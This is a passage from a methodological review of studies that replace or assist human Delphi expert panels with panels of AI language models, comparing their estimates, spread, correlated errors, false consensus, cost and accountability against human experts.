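The researchers then repeated three studies in which human experts had given estimates in two rounds. In the first, by Murray and colleagues, cybersecurity experts estimated how likely attackers were to develop working malware with help from AI models of increasing ability, from a baseline of 25% without AI. Every panel, human or AI, gave higher estimates for more capable models.

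The two human panels' estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's estimates were 5.0 points from the first panel's, and Opus 4.1's were 12.8 points from them, so GPT-5.1 was closer to the first panel than the second panel was. GPT-5.1 must therefore have been at least 11.6 points from the second panel, and a researcher who had only that panel would have judged it much less favourably. It isn't possible to tell from the study which human panel was right.

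Barrett and colleagues had asked nine experts about ten quantities in a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment. The AI panels came close to the experts' medians on probabilities but not on counts, which have no upper limit. The table shows the final medians for the most capable AI model in the scenario.

| Quantity | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
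|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attacks attempted per group | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

The written reasons do not explain the gap. Both AI panels listed the same limits on growth, such as law enforcement and a saturated market, but multiplied the starting figure by very different amounts.

The third study, by Bamber and colleagues, asked 22 ice experts how much melting ice sheets would raise the sea level by 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300. Lorenz and Fritz describe the AI panels as close to the human medians at short horizons and further away at long ones. But even for 2050, both AI panels gave about 65 millimetres under strong warming, compared with the experts' 120. For 2300, the two AI medians differed by a factor of 2.6. The original study appeared in 2019, so the models may have been trained on its results.

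### What the interquartile range of an AI panel measures

One ransomware question shows how an AI panel can produce a narrow range for a bad reason. The experts had to estimate the average ransom, and their worksheet gave an average payment of $550,000 and said that only 30% of victims pay. The human experts estimated the average among victims who pay, but most of the AI panellists multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. The table shows the AI panellists' first answers, in thousands of dollars, for the least capable AI model in the scenario. The human median was 550.

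| Role | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive security specialist | 560 | 575 |
| Malware analyst | 180 | 175 |
| AI security researcher | 180 | 180 |
| Threat intelligence analyst | 171 | 170 |
| Compliance officer | 180 | 170 |
| Median | 180 | 175 |
| IQR (inclusive formula) | 0 | 10 |

An IQR of 0 on GPT-5.1's panel would suggest perfect agreement on a figure a third as large as the experts' median. The outlier was the only panellist that had read the question as the experts did. When the mediator told the Opus 4.1 panel that one expert's estimate was notably higher than the others, that panellist cut its figure from $575,000 to $275,000, explaining that it had been an outlier. The outlier on the GPT-5.1 panel kept its estimate and correctly identified why it differed from the others. When the researchers reworded the question, all ten panellists gave initial estimates within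 6% of $550,000.

Across the ransomware questions, Lorenz and Fritz measured how far estimates differed between roles and between models, in percentage points:

| Difference between | First round | After mediation |
|---|---|---|
| Two roles on the same model | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| The same role on two models | 4.8 | 4.4 |

Changing the model made twice as much difference as changing the role. Mediation then removed four-fifths of the difference between roles but hardly any of the difference between models, because each panel saw only its own summary. The final IQR of a panel that runs on one model therefore mostly measures how readily the model follows the mediator, and it doesn't include the larger difference between models.

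Giving the models different expert roles made little difference in the malware study. Replacing the five specialists with five identical "superforecasters" changed the panels' estimates by only 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Opus 4.1. The study concludes that first-round spread and disagreement between models are better signs of uncertainty than final-round spread. Spread also narrows in human panels after feedback, but it starts out wider. In the ransomware study, the study's own measure of spread fell from 0.73 to 0.55 for the human experts, from 0.49 to 0.19 for Opus 4.1 and from 0.10 to 0.08 for GPT-5.1.

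A panel can also reach consensus without roles or mediation. Pantanowitz, Manko and colleagues (2026), in *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels*, repeated a Delphi study in which 24 experts had answered 180 questions about AI in pathology by 2030, on scales from 1 to 7. They asked each AI model every question five times and applied the original consensus rule, an IQR of at most 1. The experts had reached consensus on 141 questions (78%), while Llama 3 reached it on all 180.

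The five nearly identical answers came from a model run at a temperature of 0. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is, and at 0 the model almost always picks the most probable word, so nearly identical answers are expected. Llama 3's median differed significantly from the experts' on 46% of the questions, and no model at any temperature matched the experts' median on more than 47%.

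At higher temperatures, fewer of the models' answers differed significantly from the experts'. Pantanowitz and colleagues suggest that greater "creativity" made the answers more realistic. A simpler explanation is that a statistical test is less likely to detect a real difference when the five answers are scattered than when they are identical. The models were from 2024, but newer ones would also give the same answer each time at a temperature of 0.

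### Shared training

Using several models instead of one restores some variety, but perhaps not much. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) compared groups of five AI models with real citizens' assemblies on 12 topics, such as climate policy and healthcare. Members rated statements and ranked policies before and after a discussion, and Flechtner measured the average distance between two members' answers. Before the discussion, it was 18.8 for people and about 6.5 for the AI groups. Groups that mixed models from different companies reached about 9.5, about half the human figure.

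The models ran at a temperature of 0, which by itself reduces the spread among copies of one model but can't explain the low figure for the mixed groups. Flechtner attributes that figure to companies training their models in similar ways on overlapping text, which makes the models' answers similar from the start.

In a smaller test, Flechtner based the models' roles on citizens' real answers, grouping people with similar views and describing each group's values to one model. This raised the starting distance to 27.7, more than among people. After discussion, the citizens agreed more about which policies they preferred and somewhat more about the considerations behind them, while the models agreed more only about the considerations. Detailed roles can therefore produce a wide first-round range, but the test gives no reason to trust how that range changes afterwards.

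### Nine judges, two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) calculated how much independent information a panel of models contains. Nine models from seven companies judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct.

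For each model, Kohli made a list with a 1 for every mistake and a 0 for every correct answer, and then calculated the correlation between the lists of every two models. If the models made mistakes independently, these correlations would be close to 0. Their average was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics, due to Leslie Kish, converts this into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

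The number of effective votes is k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r), where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation. For nine judges, this is 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. The formula comes from setting the variance of the judges' average, (1 + (k − 1)r)/k, equal to 1/n, the variance for n independent votes, and solving for n. The comparison of the AI judge with the 16 managers uses the same variance of an average.

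| Judges | Effective votes if r = 0.391 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 1.95 |
| 9 | 2.18 |
| 100 | 2.52 |
| No limit | 2.56 |

As the panel grows, the number of effective votes approaches 1/r, so no panel of such models could be worth more than about 2.6.

The majority vote of the nine-model panel was correct on 72.0% of the items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been correct on about 94%. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% if the judges had been independent. On two other sets of sentences, the best single model did better than the panel.

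Using different companies' models did not help much. The average correlation was 0.44 for models from the same company and 0.39 for models from different companies. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. More sophisticated vote weighting closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

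People's mistakes also correlate, because some items are hard for everyone. Kohli estimated that ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models. The comparison is rough because Kohli drew the people's answers at random from the same hundred that defined the correct answer. The tasks also had a fixed set of answers, and the correlation may be different when models rate how important or desirable something is.

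As with Dalkey's students, a narrow spread does not reveal a shared mistake, and the correlation between errors shows how much error the IQR can miss. Suppose each judge's error has variance σ² and any two errors correlate at r. Each error then has a common part with variance rσ² and an individual part with variance (1 − r)σ². The common part shifts all the answers by the same amount, so it does not widen their spread, and taking the median does not remove it. If r is 0.391, the spread reflects 61% of the error variance. If r is 0.9, which is plausible for copies of one model, the spread reflects 10%, and the IQR would be about a third as wide as it would be if it reflected all of the error variance.

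### False consensus in groups of models

A group of models may also agree because its members see one another's answers. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, tested this with a logic puzzle called the Wason selection task. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and players must choose which to turn over to check whether every card with a vowel has an even number on its other side. The correct choice is the vowels and the odd numbers, but many people get it wrong.

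Shao used records of 100 human groups, typically of four people, who had answered the puzzle alone and then discussed it in an online chat. For each person, he set up an AI panellist with that person's first answer as its starting belief. Without this step, the models would have solved the puzzle much more often than people do. The AI groups then discussed the puzzle, using one DeepSeek model in two modes, chat and a slower reasoning mode.

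How often people had fully agreed depends on how the researcher counts. About a fifth of them never wrote a message, and the original records carry forward a silent person's last known answer, which often prevents full agreement. By that count, only 24% of the human groups agreed. Shao therefore made two fairer comparisons:

| Comparison | Groups | People | AI, chat mode | AI, reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
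| Only groups in which everyone wrote something | 45 | 51.1% | 85.2% | 95.6% |
| Only answers that people actually submitted | 98 | 52.0% | 34.0 points higher | 43.9 points higher |

The gaps in the first row are 34.1 and 44.4 points, almost the same as those in the second. Shao chose both comparisons after seeing the data. The comparison he had registered in advance used the original records and gave larger gaps of 62 and 72 points.

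Groups could agree and still be wrong. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern", 98.7% of the groups in reasoning mode agreed fully, and 74.0% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer. On the original puzzle, 84.0% had agreed on the correct answer.

Shao also hid the other members' messages. In chat mode, full agreement on the original puzzle fell from 87.0% to 31.0%, so most of it had come from the models influencing one another. In reasoning mode it fell only from 100.0% to 91.0%, so the models had mostly reached the same answer separately, as one would expect from copies of the same model. Influence and separate agreement both produce a narrow final range, but a researcher can tell them apart from the first-round answers, as with a human panel.

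Groups of AI models do not always agree too much. In a small test with 20 people in Japan who discussed the ethics of using AI to hire staff, the models kept to their assigned opinions more than the people did and converged less. An ethical question like this is closer to a rated Delphi statement than a logic puzzle is. Five groups are too few to establish a pattern, but the result is a reason not to assume that the 34 to 44 points apply to Delphi ratings. Unlike a Delphi panel, Shao's groups also exchanged messages freely and did not receive a median.

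### Models as stand-ins for security experts

*A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of real experts and AI stand-ins in security surveys. Six people from security operations centres, which monitor an organisation's systems for attacks, answered questions about their use of AI. Six models then answered in the roles of these six people, ten times each, and the researchers took the median of the ten answers for each rated item.

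The models tended towards moderate answers that resembled general best practice, even when their roles described different jobs and industries. Their answers had little in common with those of the experts they were standing in for. But there were six experts and they disagreed widely, so a poor match with any one of them is weak evidence. Two further comparisons used larger surveys.

In the first of these, the models had to reproduce the distribution of answers from an earlier study of 20 practitioners. Each model gave almost the same distribution every time, and its general shape resembled the human one. But the models gave too much weight to rare answers, and most of them did badly on a measure sensitive to such errors. In the second, the models simulated an annual industry survey for eight years between 2017 and 2025. Their answers barely changed from year to year and did not follow the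 changes in the real survey, even for years covered by their training data.

Giarimpampa and colleagues recommend using models to try out a questionnaire or suggest hypotheses, but not to replace experts. They tested mostly older or small models, so newer ones may come closer to matching experts.

### Mixed panels

In a mixed design, only people's ratings count, but AI models help with other tasks, such as redrafting statements. Nello, Tedone and colleagues (2026), in *A Controlled Comparison of Human and AI-Assisted Automated Revision of Delphi Statements*, randomly divided 50 clinicians, researchers and patient representatives into two panels of 25. Both panels rated the same 28 statements about RNA medicines, and a statement needed agreement from 75% of the panel to pass. Human reviewers rewrote the statements that failed on one panel, and an AI system rewrote those that failed on the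 other.

One component of the AI system looked for references in the panellists' comments, and another summarised the supporting documents. A search tool then found relevant passages, and a final component wrote a new version of the statement, with a log of the changes and the source for each. Two researchers checked every revision before the panel saw it.

| | Human revision | AI revision |
|---|---|---|
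| Statements that passed in round 1 | 20 of 28 | 13 of 28 |
| Statements that passed in round 2 | 26 of 28 (92.9%) | 24 of 28 (85.7%) |
| Net gain among failed statements | 6 of 8 (75%) | 11 of 15 (73%) |

The last row is the fairest comparison because the panel with the AI revisions was more critical from the start. By that measure, the two kinds of revision worked about equally well. Nello and colleagues did not send any failed statement back unchanged, so some of the gain in both panels may have come from asking for ratings again.

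A facilitator can also use a model to challenge a panel. In the study of training advice by Speed and Metwally, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the same questions as the six experts, using sources that the facilitator had approved. The facilitator could then use its answers as a summary of the published evidence and compare them with the experts' views when they diverged. Gemini's answers differed from the experts' consensus on 4 of 159 topics in strength and mixed training. One was whether beginners should lift heavy weights to failure, where the experts put more emphasis on safety.

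To test Gemini's value as a benchmark, Speed and Metwally also gave it questions from six published consensus documents and told it to use only earlier sources. They report that it fully matched 38 of 40 conclusions (95%), though elsewhere their paper gives 84% of 32. The instruction could not remove anything Gemini had learned about those documents in training, so neither figure shows that it reached the conclusions from the evidence alone. The same limitation applies to a comparison with six sleep specialists, because its insomnia questions came from one of the six documents. Gemini's rating fell on the same side as the specialists' majority on 19 of the 20 questions.

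Gemini's reasons differed from the specialists' more than its ratings did. The specialists often referred to their own experience and to what was practical, and Gemini never did. Gemini favoured a newer class of sleeping drugs because of short-term results, while the specialists worried about the lack of long-term data. A panel that used Gemini's reasons to prepare its discussion would have to add the specialists' considerations itself.

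Facilitators can use models to test the questions before any expert sees them. An ambiguity in the ransom question misled four of the five models on each AI panel, and the researchers found it by reading the models' reasoning. Such a trial costs very little and is useful even if nobody trusts the estimates.

In all these designs, the researcher should keep the models' ratings out of the panel's median and IQR. Statement B, on which the twelve hypothetical experts split into two camps, had a median of 5 and an IQR of 6. If a researcher added thirteen ratings of 8 from copies of one model, the median would be 8 and the IQR 1. The statement would then pass Shawahna's rule, although no expert had changed a rating. Flechtner takes a similar position, accepting models as tools that support people's reasoning but not as participants whose contributions count in their own right.

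### Cost, time, audit and responsibility

The table compares human panels with fully automated ones. The figures for AI panels come from the three human studies that Lorenz and Fritz repeated.

| | Human panel | Panel of AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Three to four months for three rounds | 5 to 24 minutes per study |
| Cost | Up to several hundred dollars an hour for each expert | $2 to $76 per study |
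| Repeating the study | Requires the same people or a new panel | Possible at any time, while the model remains available |
| Record of reasons | Often brief, sometimes missing | Complete record of prompts, answers and revisions |
| Responsibility | Named experts can answer for their judgement | Falls on the people who set up and used the panel |

The differences in cost and time are so large that almost no correction would eliminate them, but the figures for AI panels leave out some human work. Someone still has to define the quantities and collect the evidence, which the original researchers had already done in the repeated studies. Checking the result against people also costs extra. There are no good figures for mixed panels. Nello and colleagues conclude that their AI system greatly reduced manual work, but they did not measure time, workload or cost, and acknowledge that they can't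 make formal claims about savings.

The greatest practical advantage of an AI panel may be that researchers can change one thing and run the panel again. When Lorenz and Fritz added measurements of the ice sheets made after 2018, GPT-5.1's medians fell by 11% to 28%. Reconvened experts would have remembered their earlier answers, but the new AI panel had no access to the previous ones. It is less certain that a study can be repeated exactly. Shao points out that a company can change a model it hosts, so researchers can reproduce the same discussions only with a model they run on their own computers.

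AI panels leave a more complete record than human panels. In the ransomware study, the human experts left 13% of the reason fields blank, and their reasons averaged 234 characters, against 414 for Opus 4.1 and 736 for GPT-5.1. A long explanation may still omit how the model reached its answer. Opus 4.1's written reasons for the ransom estimates mentioned "modest increases" but not the multiplication that had produced the starting figure. That multiplication appeared only in the model's longer reasoning trace, which a researcher has to save and read separately. The change log and sources in the RNA study are easier to audit because a reader can check each edit against a document.

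A complete record doesn't make anyone responsible for the result. Nello and colleagues think that people should decide which evidence is relevant, how strong it is and how the final recommendation reads. Giarimpampa and colleagues add that researchers should disclose when and how they used AI answers, because readers could mistake them for real experts' opinions. If a guideline harms patients, human panelists can explain their ratings, and they may have had to declare their financial interests beforehand. A model can also produce an explanation when asked, but the people who chose it, wrote its roles and selected the evidence have to answer for the recommendation.
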